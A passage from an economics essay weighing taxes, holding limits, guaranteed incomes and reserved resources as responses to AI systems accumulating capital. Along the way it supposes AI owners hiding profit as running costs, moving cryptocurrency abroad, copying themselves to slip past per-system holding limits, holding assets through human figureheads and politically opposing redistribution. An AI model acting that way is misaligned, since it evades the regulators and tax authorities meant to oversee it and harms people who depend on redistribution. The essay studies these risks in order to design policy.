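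Better liability rules change how a firm behaves and how much it pays for the harm it causes, but they don't stop an honest and careful AI owner from accumulating wealth.

### Taxes on AI owners' capital

A tax on capital slows the growth of AI owners' wealth. If they start with 1 per cent of all capital and their wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than other owners' wealth, they would own half of all capital in about 92 years. A yearly tax of 3 per cent on their wealth would reduce that advantage to 2 points, and reaching half would take about 230 years. A 5 per cent tax would remove the advantage.

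Applying the same tax to everyone's capital would leave the gap at 5 points, because people's wealth would grow more slowly too. But if the government gave the revenue to people, the payments would support their incomes even as their share of capital shrank. When AI owners held nearly everything, people would receive payments worth almost 5 per cent of all capital each year.

AI owners could avoid a tax on profit by reporting no profit. An AI manager can spend the firm's money on its own projects and record the spending as a running cost. A tax on wealth is harder to avoid this way, but an AI can move cryptocurrency abroad or hide who holds the key. Land and power stations are the easiest assets to tax because they stay where they are. Legal rights for AI might help the tax authorities, since an owner that wants a court to protect its property has to say what it owns.

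The government must also want to keep collecting the tax. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents capital owners and faces a possible revolt by workers. The state can slow automation, redistribute income or repress the workers. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners have more reason to support a coup as capital accumulates. The owners in the model are human, but AI owners with political influence could have similar reasons to oppose redistribution. A tax that works only after they have become rich may therefore come too late.

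### Limits on what AI may hold

A limit on holdings directly affects who owns the capital. If it applies to each AI system separately, a system can evade it by making copies of itself. For example, a system that may hold no more than 1 per cent of the energy supply can make 75 copies and hold 75 per cent through them. A limit on the combined holdings of all AI owners avoids this, but regulators would have to identify every AI owner, including those that hold assets through human figureheads.

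Suppose the law limited AI owners to 10 per cent of all capital. With a 5-point advantage, they would reach the limit after about 48 years. After that, they would have to spend or give away whatever they could no longer save. If they spent it on electricity, energy prices would rise. People would keep their capital but might pay more for heating.

The effect of a limit therefore depends on which capital it covers. In the energy example, people could buy 62 of the 100 units when AI owners held no energy, but only 40 when they held most of it. A ban on AI ownership of energy would be narrower than a ban on all AI ownership and probably easier to enforce, but AI owners could still buy the other 38 units.

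### Guaranteed incomes and reserved resources

Korinek's proposals include guaranteeing people an income and reserving some resources for them. A guaranteed income replaces lost wages and dividends, but it doesn't stop AI owners from bidding up prices. Suppose a household receives 20 and spends 4 of it on energy. That buys 20 units at a price of 0.20, but only about 14 at 0.29. The government could raise the payment as the price of necessities rises. This would require more tax revenue, so AI owners could undermine the guaranteed income by avoiding the taxes that pay for it.

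Reserving resources protects people from the bidding itself. In the energy example, people's 17 bought only 59 units because AI owners were spending 12 in the same market. Now suppose the law reserves 85 units for people at 0.20 each. People's 17 buys all 85, and the AI owners have to share the other 15, which pushes their price up to

12 / 15 = 0.80.

Energy producers still earn 29 in total. Unlike a tax, this helps people without anyone having to measure the AI owners' income or wealth.

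If the law allows resale, anyone who buys a unit at 0.20 could sell it to an AI owner for up to 0.80. People could profit from this, but poor households might sell energy they need. Permanent rights to land or energy would be even more tempting to sell. Impatient people could sell them one by one, as they sell their capital in Becker's model, until AI owners held most of them. A ban on selling these rights would prevent this, but would also stop some sales that would make both sides better off.

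AI owners might also argue about what counts as energy for people. If an AI-owned firm prints funeral programmes for human customers, its electricity partly serves those customers and partly helps to earn the AI owner's profit. A broad definition would let AI owners back into the reserved market, while a narrow one would make ordinary goods more expensive. Reserving energy only for household meters would be simpler, but an AI owner could still pay someone to run a server at home.
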